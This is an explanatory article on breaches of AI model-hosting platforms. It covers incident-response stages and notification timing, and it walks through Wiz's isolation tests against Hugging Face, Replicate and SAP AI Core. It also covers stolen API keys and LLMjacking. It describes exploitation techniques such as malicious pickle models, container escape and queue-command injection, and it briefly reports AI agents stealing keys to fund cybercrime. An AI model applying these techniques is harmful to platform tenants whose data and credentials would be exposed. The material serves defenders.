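# Containment and customer notification after a breach of a shared AI model-hosting platform

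## What a shared model-hosting platform holds and what a breach response consists of

A model-hosting platform is an online service that stores AI models for its customers, runs them, or does both. Hugging Face, Replicate and Fireworks AI are among the best known. Large models need expensive graphics processors, which many companies prefer to share and rent rather than buy. Each customer is then a tenant, one of several whose work runs on the same machines. This arrangement has a long-standing weakness of cloud computing, which is that an intruder who gets into the provider may reach the data of many companies at once.

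Intruders got in repeatedly in 2026. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion in July, and Fireworks AI disclosed two in the autumn. The security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). (The count takes in services that host AI applications as well as services that host models. Wiz found no common flaw, and too little evidence to blame one group for all of it.)

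After a breach, the provider has to stop the intruder, work out what was taken and tell the people affected. How far it can succeed depends on what the platform held. Following a single request is the simplest way to see what that includes.

### One request, from token to log

Notion, which sells workspace software, has a feature called Insights that shows administrators how their staff use its AI assistant. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the company ran classification jobs for this feature on Fireworks. Such a job sends a stream of requests, each containing text that somebody typed. Requests take roughly the same route on any platform.

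Notion's program sends the text, known as the prompt, over an encrypted connection. It also sends an access token, a long string of characters that identifies the paying account. The platform checks the token and starts counting usage for the bill. The token is often the only proof of who the sender is, so anyone with a copy can send requests as Notion.

A router then picks a machine that has the right model loaded. The router and the machine may belong to different companies. Hugging Face, for example, runs a routing service that passes requests to partner firms. On the service's *Security & Compliance* page, Hugging Face promises that it stores neither the request nor the response, and it refers customers to each partner's policy for how that partner handles the data.

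On the machine, the model runs in a container, a packaged program kept separate from others but usually sharing the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. The container loads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, into the graphics processor's memory. Running the model on an input to get an output is called inference. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by Replicate staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024), describes another layer on Replicate's platform. There, the model's container takes its instructions from "director", a companion process running beside it. Director has the secrets (passwords, keys or tokens that let one program use another service) for communicating with the rest of Replicate's systems. The model is not supposed to have access to these secrets.

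After the output goes back to Notion, Fireworks AI's default policy is to keep very little. Under *Zero Data Retention*, which covers open models, it holds prompts and outputs only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and only while the request runs. If the platform caches the start of a prompt to save work on the next one, that part stays in memory for several minutes. Fireworks does log metadata, such as the length of each request.

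After a breach, the retention policy is not enough to establish what data was there to steal, because policies have exceptions and hosts can fail to follow them. One Fireworks interface, the Response API, stores whole conversations for 30 days unless the customer switches storage off. OpenAI, which runs its own models for customers, by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and responses. Fireworks had agreed by contract to keep none of Notion's data, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some, as KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) reports from Notion's help page. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) points out that Notion's notice does not explain why the transcripts were there.

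### Shared endpoints, dedicated deployments and public repositories

The route above is for a shared endpoint, where many tenants send requests to the same running copy of a model and pay for what they use. In a dedicated deployment, the platform reserves processors for one tenant, which often runs its own model on them. Hugging Face bills dedicated deployments for the hours the machines run, according to its *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation*. Its *Security & Compliance* page for the same product recommends that organisations connect over a private link, which keeps the endpoint off the public internet.

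A dedicated deployment only partly separates a tenant from the platform's other customers. It usually still shares the systems that check tokens, start containers, collect logs and send bills, as well as the provider's staff accounts. Fireworks AI describes its dedicated workloads as running in "logically isolated environments", which means that software keeps the tenants apart. A tenant who wants more separation can have Fireworks AI run inference in the tenant's own cloud account, which leaves less of the tenant's data with the provider.

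Anyone can publish a model or dataset on Hugging Face's main site, and anyone can download it. An attacker has no reason to steal these public files but may want to alter them, because an altered copy reaches everyone who downloads it afterwards. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face therefore looked for tampering with public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that it hosts for users) and found no evidence of any, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The site also stores private models and datasets, for which the main concern is theft.

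### What there is to steal, and what can be taken back

A platform that offers all three services holds a lot of customer material, some of it from training. A customer who adjusts a model on its own examples has to put those examples where the platform can read them. The training often produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a large model for one customer's purpose. Fireworks AI treats training separately from its no-storage rule for inference, and its *Secure Training* guide covers what the company retains from training and how customers delete it.

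| What the platform holds | What an intruder can do with a copy | Can anyone undo the exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, or study it for weaknesses | No. The owner can train a new model, but the thief keeps the old one |
| Adapters | Reproduce the customer's version, given the large model underneath, which is often public | No |
| Training datasets | Read them, or train another model on them | No |
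| Prompts and outputs | Read whatever people typed and whatever the model answered | No, although the customer can revoke any password or key that someone pasted in |
| Logs | Learn who used which model and when, and sometimes what they wrote | No |
| Access tokens for the platform | Send requests and fetch files as the customer | Partly. Revocation stops further use |
| Customers' secrets for other services | Spend the customer's money elsewhere, or read its data there | Partly. Revocation stops further use but recovers nothing already copied |
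| Billing records | Commit fraud, or write convincing false invoices | Mostly no. A bank can replace a card number, but not a payment history |

The data stolen from Fireworks included much of what is in this table. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists billing information, invoices, payment history, secrets and datasets, and KIberblick adds incomplete model weights.

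The division between secrets, which a customer can revoke, and other data, which nobody can recall, is less clear in practice because a stolen secret can expose data that contains more secrets. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had issued Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two used for sharing data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that an attacker used the exposed key to copy records of coding sessions, some of which contained credentials that opened other tools Cursor used. Cursor deactivated the first key, but the attacker had already copied the records and the credentials in them.

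Customers are often advised to keep their data in their own storage and give the platform an access key. This is sound advice because the platform then holds less data, but a thief who steals the key can reach whatever the customer has allowed it to open.

### Files from strangers

These platforms are at particular risk partly because of how they earn their money. At Replicate, nickstenning and colleagues write, "a big part of our business boils down to taking code from users" and running it on the company's production machines. Ordinary cloud providers do that too, but much of the code that AI hosting platforms receive looks like data.

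Wiz, whose researchers tested Hugging Face's defences and reported their findings to the company, said that AI models are in practice code. Many models are saved in pickle, a format of the programming language Python that can include instructions from the model's author, which the computer carries out as it opens the file. Safer formats exist, including Safetensors, which stores the model's numbers without any instructions. Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and flags the ones it considers dangerous, but at the time of Wiz's research it would still run a flagged model because so many of its users depended on the format.

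Datasets can carry code as well. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began when the platform's software processed a malicious dataset and, in doing so, ran the attacker's instructions on an internal machine.

Once untrusted code is running, security depends on how well the platform isolates it. A container provides fairly weak isolation, since a flaw in the shared kernel can let a program escape. The provider's greatest fear is cross-tenant access, where one tenant, or an intruder posing as one, reaches another tenant's data or models. Wiz's researchers obtained secrets inside Hugging Face's system that could have given them this access.

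Some breaches don't involve malicious files. In the first Fireworks incident, the intruder used internal credentials, according to Infobae. In the second, the breach came through an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks's development machines. Either route would work against almost any technology company, but an intruder can take more from an AI host because so many customers store working keys to other paid services there.

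### The stages of a response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guidance on incident response, which is voluntary for private companies. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced a 2012 version that described the work as a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and review. According to the paper, most incidents in 2012 were narrow and over within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new version groups the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself, and lessons feed back into all six as soon as they are learned. In plain terms, a response consists of detecting the breach, containing it, removing the intruder, rebuilding systems,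 telling those affected and learning from what happened. The new version leaves out most of the earlier detailed instructions on the ground that technologies differ too much, so a model-hosting company has to work out the particulars itself.

Detection means watching for odd events and declaring an incident once they meet criteria set in advance. A provider has an advantage over its customers here because it sees many accounts at once and may notice a pattern that isn't visible in any one of them.

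Containment means stopping the intruder from reaching more systems or taking more data. On a model-hosting platform, that could involve halting a container, cutting a machine off from the network or revoking a stolen credential. But shutting down a shared endpoint also shuts down the products of every downstream customer, meaning every business that builds on the platform and has users of its own. Nelson and colleagues leave decisions this large to the company's leadership. They suggest setting the criteria in advance, including how long each measure may last, for example hours for an emergency fix and two weeks for a temporary one.

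A provider can also delay containment and watch the intruder to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous and want lawyers to discuss it first. The case against waiting looks even stronger on a shared platform, because the provider would be risking other people's data.

Removing the intruder, called eradication in the guidance, covers deleting malicious software, disabling hijacked accounts and closing the flaws that let the intruder in, on every affected machine. Staff then restore systems from clean copies, which they must first check for tampering. For a model host, those copies include the packaged containers and the model files. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines in July and verified its container images and published software packages. Nelson and colleagues add that a company may have to replace the hardware itself if the intruder is very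 skilled.

Some incident-response guidance lists changing passwords as part of recovery. A platform that holds other companies' keys can hardly wait until then to replace them, because a stolen key gives access to a company's systems for as long as it works.

To tell people about a breach, the provider coordinates with those who are helping, formally notifies customers and regulators, responds to the public, and may share technical details with other companies that face the same attackers. To learn from the breach, the provider eventually writes an account of the incident and the response, though Nelson and colleagues want lessons shared well before then.

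### Who does what

The provider can't take some of these steps itself. Fireworks can revoke a token that it issued, but a customer that stored a key to its Amazon account on the platform has to revoke that key through Amazon. Full rotation, which means replacing a secret and revoking the old one, also requires changing every program that used it, and only the customer knows which programs those are. Northflank, a platform for running applications, was in this position on 30 October 2026, when it told customers to assume that the intruder had all the settings in which they stored passwords and keys, and to revoke and replace all of those secrets.

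Nelson and colleagues call the arrangement a shared responsibility model, in which an organisation transfers some of its duties to a provider. They want the contract to spell out who does what, how information flows and who has authority to act. The customer and provider should agree before a breach whether the provider may switch off the customer's service to contain an attack, and whether it may tell other customers, with the names removed, what happened.

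Broadly, the provider is responsible for the machines, the isolation between tenants, its own staff's accounts and the access logs. The customer is responsible for the data it sends, how much access its keys grant and notifying its own users. Fireworks AI lists isolation, encryption and tamper-protected access logs among its measures, along with an incident plan that includes notifying customers. Encrypting stored data protects it from someone who steals a disk, but does much less against an intruder with the running service's credentials, because the service has to decrypt the data to use it. Confidential computing, which runs programs in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read, is an attempt to reduce that exposure.

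However, the customer can't do its part of the response without the provider's evidence. Notion could identify the conversations the attackers had taken only after Fireworks handed over the affected dataset on 8 November. It wrote to the affected customers the next day. According to Infobae, on 11 November Notion revoked keys to its own service that it had found in those customers' messages.

European data law makes a related distinction for personal data between controllers, which decide why and how to use the data, and processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. A firm whose employees type into Notion would normally be the controller, with Notion as its processor and Fireworks as a further processor used by Notion. News of a breach at Fireworks would therefore go from Fireworks to Notion, and then to the firm that has to answer to its employees.

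### Early notice and accurate notice

Breaches can be compared using three dates: when the provider detected the breach, when it first told customers directly, and when it confirmed what the intruder had taken. Time to first notice runs from detection to the first direct message to affected customers. Time to confirmed scope runs from detection until a customer learns exactly which of its data the intruder took. Neither measure includes the time the intruder had access before detection. A public post does not mark the end of either period. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July 2026, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data, and it promised to contact affected parties directly.

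Fireworks says it detected its second intrusion on 24 October. It first notified Notion on 2 November, nine days after detection, and confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, fifteen days after detection. These intervals apply only if Notion's transcripts were taken in the second intrusion, which the sequence of events suggests but the published accounts do not state explicitly.

Stolen keys are the main reason to warn customers quickly. Wiz traced two companies whose keys intruders had taken from one of the platforms hit that autumn. In both cases, Infobae reports, someone tested the keys within 30 minutes. Heavy use of the first key began only on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls to an Amazon AI service in 30 hours. The second key surfaced after seven days in what looked like a resale pool and was used for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. At list prices, the calls made with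 the two keys came to more than $100,000. Two cases are not many, but in both, even a vague warning within three days would have left time to revoke the key before nearly all of the damage.

Accuracy takes longer. Nelson and colleagues call determining an incident's magnitude one of the most challenging parts of the work, and they warn that a superficial search leads to underestimates. Fireworks' first message to Notion, on 2 November, for example, reported data that turned out to be synthetic test material with nothing from customers in it. The early notice still did some good, because Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there the day after. But Notion's customers had no reason to change a password until 9 November, because the possibility that real conversations were involved only came up on the 6th.

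Warning too broadly also causes problems. A notice like Northflank's leads every customer to replace every key, including customers the intruder never affected, and if a provider does this too often, customers will stop reading its warnings. A provider may also hesitate to put in writing a statement it might have to retract. Where the law sets a deadline, the provider may have to send the first message before anyone knows which customers were affected.

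Splitting the notice in two eases the conflict, and the asset table suggests where to split it. Customers can revoke their keys as soon as they hear that someone else may have them, and every hour of delay matters. For stolen prompts, customers can revoke only the credentials people pasted into them, and they need the text to find those. Notion therefore let the owners of affected workspaces retrieve and read the stolen transcripts.

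## Flaws found by researchers at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 Wiz tested how well three AI hosts kept their customers separate. Its researchers signed up as customers of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, a service on which businesses train and run models, and uploaded malicious code. At all three, the code could get out of the researchers' share of the machines and into other customers'. Wiz told the companies privately and published its findings after they had made repairs. No attacker is known to have used these flaws, so each company had to decide whether it needed to tell customers about one that perhaps nobody else had found.

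### Two tests at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's Inference API lets people try out a model on the company's machines. To test it, researchers at Wiz altered a copy of the file for GPT-2, a small public language model, and uploaded it as a private model. The altered model answered ordinary questions as GPT-2 would, but a prompt containing a keyword they had chosen made it run their commands on Hugging Face's machine.

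The model ran in a container in a cluster, a group of machines that a program called Kubernetes manages together. Hugging Face rented these machines from Amazon. Each machine can get its own identity and credentials from an internal Amazon service called the metadata service, but the container could get them too. With these credentials, the researchers could act as the machine instead of as one tenant on it. They listed everything running in the cluster and fetched secrets to prove that an attacker could go further. Wiz recommended an Amazon setting that limits how far the metadata service's responses travel, so that they reach the machine but not the containers on it.

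The other test concerned Spaces, where a customer supplies a recipe and Hugging Face builds a container from it. Hugging Face had isolated the finished application well, so the researchers could not break out of it. They put their code in the recipe's build steps instead, which ran on a separate machine. That machine saved its results to an internal registry that stored container images (the packaged files from which containers start) for other customers too. Any build could read and overwrite every image in the registry. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered copy, which Hugging Face would have run under that customer's name. Wiz recommended requiring a login to the registry, even from internal machines.

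Wiz published its findings on 4 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*, and Hugging Face published its own account at the same time. Hugging Face acknowledged shortcomings in its isolated computing environments, said it had resolved all the issues, and reported that it had more strictly separated the areas where models run from the rest. It also chose to keep accepting pickle files. It gave customers general safety advice but did not say when it had learned of the flaws, when it had fixed them or whether it had looked for earlier misuse.

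### Replicate: a model and its helper on one network

Replicate published much more. Its design relied on keeping each model away from the secrets held by director, the process that runs alongside it. *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how Wiz researchers packaged a hostile model in Cog, Replicate's container format, uploaded it and gained administrator rights inside their container. Some defences worked. The researchers could not easily break out to the underlying machine, and the container had no credentials for the cluster.

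But the model and director shared a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of programs their own view of the network, with its own addresses and connections. From the model, the researchers could not read director's memory or files, but they could read its unencrypted network traffic. One of director's connections went to a central queue of requests from many customers. Each request included the prompt and some details about the person who sent it. The queue required a password, which the researchers didn't have, but director had already logged in. They inserted their own commands into director's open connection, and the queue ran them.

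To demonstrate the attack, Wiz's researchers used a request from a second account of their own. They found it in the queue and changed the address where Replicate would send the result. Their server then received the prompt and the model's output, and they showed they could also alter the output. The same method would have worked on any customer's request, and Wiz says an attacker could also have queried customers' private models.

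The attack needed both raw access to the shared network and unencrypted traffic on it, nickstenning and colleagues explain. Replicate already knew the traffic was unencrypted, but had put off encrypting it because it thought network isolation gave it more time. It had overlooked that the two containers shared a namespace.

After Wiz's report in January 2024, Replicate's staff started work on the encryption. When they consulted Wiz, its researchers advised them to remove the models' raw network access if possible. Replicate did so within 24 hours, on 2 February, just over two weeks after the report. It could presumably have made the change in the first week if the two sides had discussed it then.

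The change was quick because it only altered the permissions containers start with. Linux splits an administrator's powers into separate "capabilities". NET_RAW lets a program read and write network packets directly, and NET_ADMIN lets it reconfigure the network. A model without these two can still use its own connections, but it can't listen to director's or forge packets that seem to come from director. However, the model and director still shared a network, and the traffic was still readable, so any later mistake that gave a model those permissions back would have made the attack possible again.

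Encryption took until 20 February because every internal service that exchanges traffic with a model's containers has to support it. Replicate used TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. An eavesdropper can't read TLS traffic. An attacker can't insert commands either, because each message carries a code that only the two ends of the connection can compute, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. Encryption is the more lasting repair because it protects the traffic even if a model regains raw network access.

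Encryption does not, however, stop an attacker who gets into one end of the connection and takes the password. Researchers found this problem in Replicate's queue the following year.

Replicate told the public on 23 May, 111 days after it had removed the network permissions.

### SAP AI Core: a repair that lasted twelve days

SAP AI Core lets customers run their own code, so the researchers didn't need a disguised model. All of their container's traffic had to pass through a proxy, which blocked access to the internal network. According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, SAP stopped customers from running as administrator but let them choose almost any other user identity, including the proxy's. The proxy's own traffic was exempt from the blocking, so the researchers used its identity to get around the restrictions.

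Several services on the internal network gave access to anyone who could reach them. Six file stores required no password and held customers' code and training data in folders sorted by customer number. The researchers used a deployment service to make themselves administrators of the whole cluster. As administrators, they could read the keys that customers had stored for their own accounts at Amazon and elsewhere. They demonstrated this by retrieving the keys in their own account, all in plain text.

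They also obtained credentials for reading and changing the container images in SAP's registries. This was the second host, after Hugging Face, where a customer could have tampered with images that others would run. *Push-Pull-Pwn* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes the same kind of attack at five companies, including Alibaba Cloud and IBM Cloud. Altered images can spread from a customer's environment to production systems and developers' computers, because all fetch images from the same place.

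SAP made its first repair on 16 February 2024 and rotated what Wiz calls the relevant secrets. On 28 February, Wiz bypassed the repair using two new flaws. SAP finished fixing everything on 15 May. As long as the internal services trusted the network, each new way past the proxy led to the same data. Wiz concluded that securing those services would have reduced the affair to a minor incident.

| Host | Wiz's report | First repair | Last repair | Public notice |
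|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Date not published | Date not published | By 4 April 2024 | 4 April 2024 |
| Replicate | Mid-January 2024 | 2 February | 20 February | 23 May |
| SAP AI Core | 25 January 2024 | 16 February | 15 May | 17 July |

If Wiz's report counts as the moment of detection, public notice took about 18 weeks at Replicate and nearly 25 at SAP. Replicate does not mention an earlier direct message to customers, and Wiz's timeline for SAP does not include one.

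Wiz wrote of both Replicate and SAP that "no customer data was compromised". But Hillai Ben-Sasson, one of the researchers, told TechTarget in *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code". Both statements can be true if "accessed" means that the researchers could have opened the files, or if "compromised" means that a criminal obtained them. Wiz's reports mostly describe what an attacker could have done, and Wiz used its own accounts for the most sensitive demonstrations. It did not say which other customers' files its researchers had opened, if any, which a company with a secret model on one of these services might reasonably have wanted to know.

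### One container flaw at several hosts

Wiz then looked for a flaw that many hosts would share and found one in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that lets containers use NVIDIA's graphics processors. The toolkit sets up each container with the host machine's privileges. According to Wiz, the toolkit checked a list of files before making them available inside the container, but a malicious container could change what those files pointed to after the check. This gave the container access to the host's entire file system. An attacker needed only to supply the container image, which these platforms let customers do.

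Ben-Sasson and Riancho tried this against Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025). According to a published summary of their talk, the impact at Azure was minor, at Replicate they moved further into the system and alerted its defenders, and at DigitalOcean they took over the whole service. They also presented the work at the Black Hat conference on 6 August 2025 as *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (Wiz, 2025).

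At Replicate, the researchers searched the host machine's files and found the password to the central queue, which Wiz had also reached in 2024. Ben-Sasson and Riancho list the potential consequences as reading and interfering with prompts and outputs from both public and private models. Neither of the 2024 repairs prevented this, because the researchers could log in without listening to director's traffic or forging its packets. A password that gave access only to the requests meant for that one machine would have limited the damage.

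The consequences were worse at DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, where the host machine held credentials with broad powers over a cluster of more than 700 machines. These credentials gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets. The flaw was the same in all three cases, and the abstract of SecTor's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025) attributes the difference to how each company had built its service.

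Surviving one attack is little evidence that a service will resist the next, and Azure's good result did not last. In *Lost in Normalization*, a talk listed by Black Hat (2026), researchers described breaking the isolation of Azure Container Instances for graphics processors by another route. They stole credentials for other tenants' private registries and could alter images in a registry that the service relied on. The service closed shortly after they reported this. Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* describes an earlier way for one Azure Container Instances customer to run code in other customers' containers.

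Wiz advises assuming that any container can fail and putting at least one stronger barrier around it, such as a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. If every tenant has a separate virtual machine, an intruder who escapes from a container can still reach only that tenant's data. Ben-Sasson and Riancho also recommend gVisor, a Google program that runs between a container and the kernel and handles most of the container's requests. However, Wiz had confirmed that the NVIDIA flaw also worked against gVisor, although the last step of the attack needed adjusting on some systems.

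Renting whole machines doesn't guarantee isolation either. Katchinskiy and Kadkoda report in *Too Close to the Metal* that, as paying customers of graphics-processor clouds, they reached shared storage, the high-speed network between machines, and the small controller that an operator uses to manage a server remotely.

### What "no evidence" can support

Replicate wrote that it had found no evidence that anyone besides Wiz's researchers knew of the 2024 flaw or that anyone had exploited it. It did not say what it had examined. The significance of the lack of evidence depends on whether a real attack would have left traces in Replicate's records.

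Eavesdropping would have left very few traces. A model that only listens to the network sends nothing, so a log of connections between machines would look the same either way. To detect it, Replicate would have needed a record of each container's system calls, particularly any used to read raw network packets.

Tampering is easier to find. A full record of the commands sent to the queue would have shown some odd ones, although a list of logins would have shown only director, because Wiz sent its commands over director's connection. Replicate could also have compared the address each customer gave for results with the address it sent them to. It could have looked for eavesdropping tools in the container images that customers had uploaded and not since deleted. All these records would have to go back to the day when models and director first shared a network, which may have been long before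 Wiz's report.

Even with complete logs, security teams can mistake an attack for normal activity. Microsoft describes an attack on AI clusters in which a running container installs a malicious software package. Legitimate containers install packages thousands of times a day, so security teams have learned to ignore these installs. The malicious package then contacts the metadata service, the kind of service Wiz used to get into Hugging Face. AI containers also have ordinary reasons to contact it.

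Replicate could use Wiz's tests to check whether its logs would show an intrusion. It knew what the researchers had done and could ask them exactly when. If its staff could find that activity in the logs, then finding nothing similar from anyone else was some evidence that no one else had done the same. If Wiz's activity didn't appear, another intruder's might not have either.

How much a finding of "no evidence" should reassure customers depends on how likely the search was to detect an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 5% chance beforehand that somebody had exploited the flaw. If a search would catch 90% of such attacks, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it would catch only 10%, the chance stays at about 4.5%. A provider can truthfully write "no evidence" in either case, so customers would learn much more if it also said which logs it searched,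 how far back they went and whether the researchers' own activity showed up in them.

### Whether to tell customers about a flaw nobody is known to have used

A provider has good reasons to wait until it has finished the repair before disclosing a flaw. Customers cannot patch the provider's servers, and attackers who learn that a service has trouble keeping its tenants apart know where to start looking. SAP's case supports waiting, because if SAP had announced the flaws after its first repair, it would have drawn attention to a service that Wiz was about to break into again.

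NVIDIA had to disclose the flaws in its container toolkit because hosts had to install the patches themselves. Wiz reported the first flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a patch on 26 September. Wiz then announced the flaw without explaining how to exploit it. This caution proved useful because the patch was incomplete, as NVIDIA's security team discovered and Trend Micro also found in *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*. Wiz withheld the details until a new version fixed the problem in 2025. It waited much less with the next flaw in the same toolkit. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July 2025, and Wiz released a working demonstration two days later. Hosts that hadn't updated by then were at risk of attack by anyone who had read it.

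The case for earlier notice is that customers of a hosted service can sometimes protect themselves. SAP AI Core held working keys to customers' accounts at other companies, and until SAP finished its repairs, another customer with Wiz's skills might have been able to read them. Only the customers could replace those keys, and they could have done so the same day they learned of the problem.

Customers also have evidence that the provider lacks. If someone had copied an Amazon key out of SAP AI Core and used it, the traces would be in the customer's Amazon logs, which SAP cannot see. A provider that investigates alone therefore has only part of the evidence. Amazon's standard event history covers 90 days, but the public learned of SAP's flaws 174 days after Wiz reported them. By then, a customer that had not arranged to keep its logs longer could not check the weeks before the first repair.

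The need to finish repairs also doesn't explain the whole delay. SAP waited 63 days after its last repair. Replicate waited 93 days after encrypting its traffic and gave no reason. Replicate's wait probably harmed customers less than SAP's did, because Replicate's flaw mainly exposed prompts and outputs rather than keys.

A provider could largely address both concerns by making the quick repair first, then telling customers which of their keys had been exposed and for how long, without explaining how to exploit the flaw. A message to thousands of customers will leak, and the quick repair may fail, as SAP found. But if the flaw exposed live keys to other services, those risks seem smaller than the risk of relying on logs that may have missed a theft and leaving every customer's keys in use for months. Waiting for the full repair is easier to defend if the flaw exposed nothing that customers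 could revoke or check.

### What the hosts have changed since

Hugging Face has added outside checks on its software and on what users upload. Before releasing version 5.0 of Gradio, its tool for building small AI applications, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review it (*Application security assessment*, 2025). In October 2025 it began working with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2025), which has been adding tools that look for dangerous instructions in model files. These checks reduce the number of malicious files that get in, but they do less to limit what such a file can reach once it runs, which was the weakness in both of Wiz's tests. In July 2026 intruders again got onto Hugging Face's internal machines through an uploaded file.

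SAP invites outside researchers to report flaws in its cloud products and publicly credits those who do, according to its *Security issue management* page. Under its shared responsibility model, SAP protects the platform, and customers manage access and configuration.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) announced its purchase of Replicate on 17 November 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Cloudflare plans to move Replicate's platform onto its own infrastructure. Cloudflare assured existing users that their programs would continue to work without interruption. The move could replace the queue and the network layout that Wiz broke into twice, but Replicate's tenants will then depend on isolation that neither of Wiz's published tests examined.

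## Stolen customer keys: Hugging Face Spaces in 2024 and Braintrust in 2026

On 31 May 2024, eight weeks after Wiz published its tests of the platform, Hugging Face announced that an intruder might have read keys that customers had stored on Spaces. Braintrust, which evaluates AI models for its customers, had a similar breach in May 2026. Each company could disable only some of the stolen keys itself. The rest kept working until customers learned of the breach and revoked them.

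### Why platforms store keys to other services

A program that uses a paid AI model has to send a key with every request. Usually nobody is there to type it in, so the key has to be stored somewhere the program can read it. For example, a small Hugging Face application that sends visitors' questions to an OpenAI model and looks up answers in a private dataset would need an OpenAI key and a Hugging Face token. Hosts let customers enter these as secrets or environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. This keeps the keys out of the application's code, which is often public on Spaces.

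Braintrust needs its customers' keys because it sends test prompts to models through their accounts. Console, a service from the coding-agent maker OpenCode, stores a team's keys so that members can share a model without each having a copy of the keys. This is sensible for the team, but it puts many teams' keys in one place. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that each tool of this kind becomes a "credential warehouse".

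Many of these keys have no expiry date. After a breach at the cloud host Vercel, a security executive called them "fixed passwords" in IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026).

### What a thief gains

The quickest way to make money from a stolen AI key is to sell access through it, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one resale service from the same research, Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited access to the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls with stolen keys in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly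 a million dollars, or about $2,000 for each minute before the keys were revoked.

Thieves are much more discreet before they start selling. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) followed the two company keys that Wiz traced that autumn. After a single test request, each key received only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked. Each key's owner had used it heavily through the breached platform, so the extra calls would have been easy to miss.

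Even heavy use of a stolen key can go unnoticed. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, lost a key in March 2026 through a researcher's badly secured server. The thief used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. This didn't stand out to METR's staff, who were used to running large experiments and seeing odd error messages. The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on the key.

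Some keys also give access to data. Wiz found a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of one AI company's code that gave access to about a thousand private models, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. The data may contain more keys, as Cursor found after the Fireworks breach. Help Net Security describes an intruder who searched a company's database tables for administrator passwords, and others who created their own accounts, including one disguised as an internal billing tool. Such accounts keep working after the company revokes the original key.

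Attackers can also use stolen keys to fund further thefts. Amazon found a campaign in October 2026 in which AI agents took keys from exposed applications, tested them and added them to a shared pool. The attackers used this pool to pay for the models that ran the agents, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

### Hugging Face's notice

Hugging Face wrote in *Space secrets leak disclosure* that earlier that week it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, "specifically related to Spaces secrets". It suspected that the intruder could have read some of the secrets. Kovacs noted in *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* that the company published the disclosure on a Friday, so it had detected the access at most a few days earlier.

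By then Hugging Face had revoked some of its own tokens that users had stored among their secrets and emailed the tokens' owners. It had also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities, which it did not name. It advised users to replace any key or token.

Hugging Face mentioned emailing only the people whose tokens it had revoked. Someone whose Space held only an OpenAI key may have had to learn about the breach from the public post. That person needed an email more than those who got one, because Hugging Face could not revoke an OpenAI key.

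The company that issued a key checks each request against its own records. When it marks the key as invalid, every copy stops working, including the thief's. If Hugging Face had deleted an OpenAI key from a Space, the user's application would have stopped working, but the thief could still have used the key. A host therefore contains the theft of other companies' keys largely by telling people about it.

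The host can alert the company that issued a stolen key as well as the customer. OpenCode alerted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google after intruders reached Console in October 2026. Railway, which hosts applications, suffered a breach the same month and asked AI providers to revoke all the keys at once. An issuer can revoke a key while the customer is asleep, but doing so without warning also stops the customer's product from working. AI providers also can't replace a stolen password to a customer's own database. Even with the providers' help, Railway's attackers ran up an estimated $740,000 in unauthorised use, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

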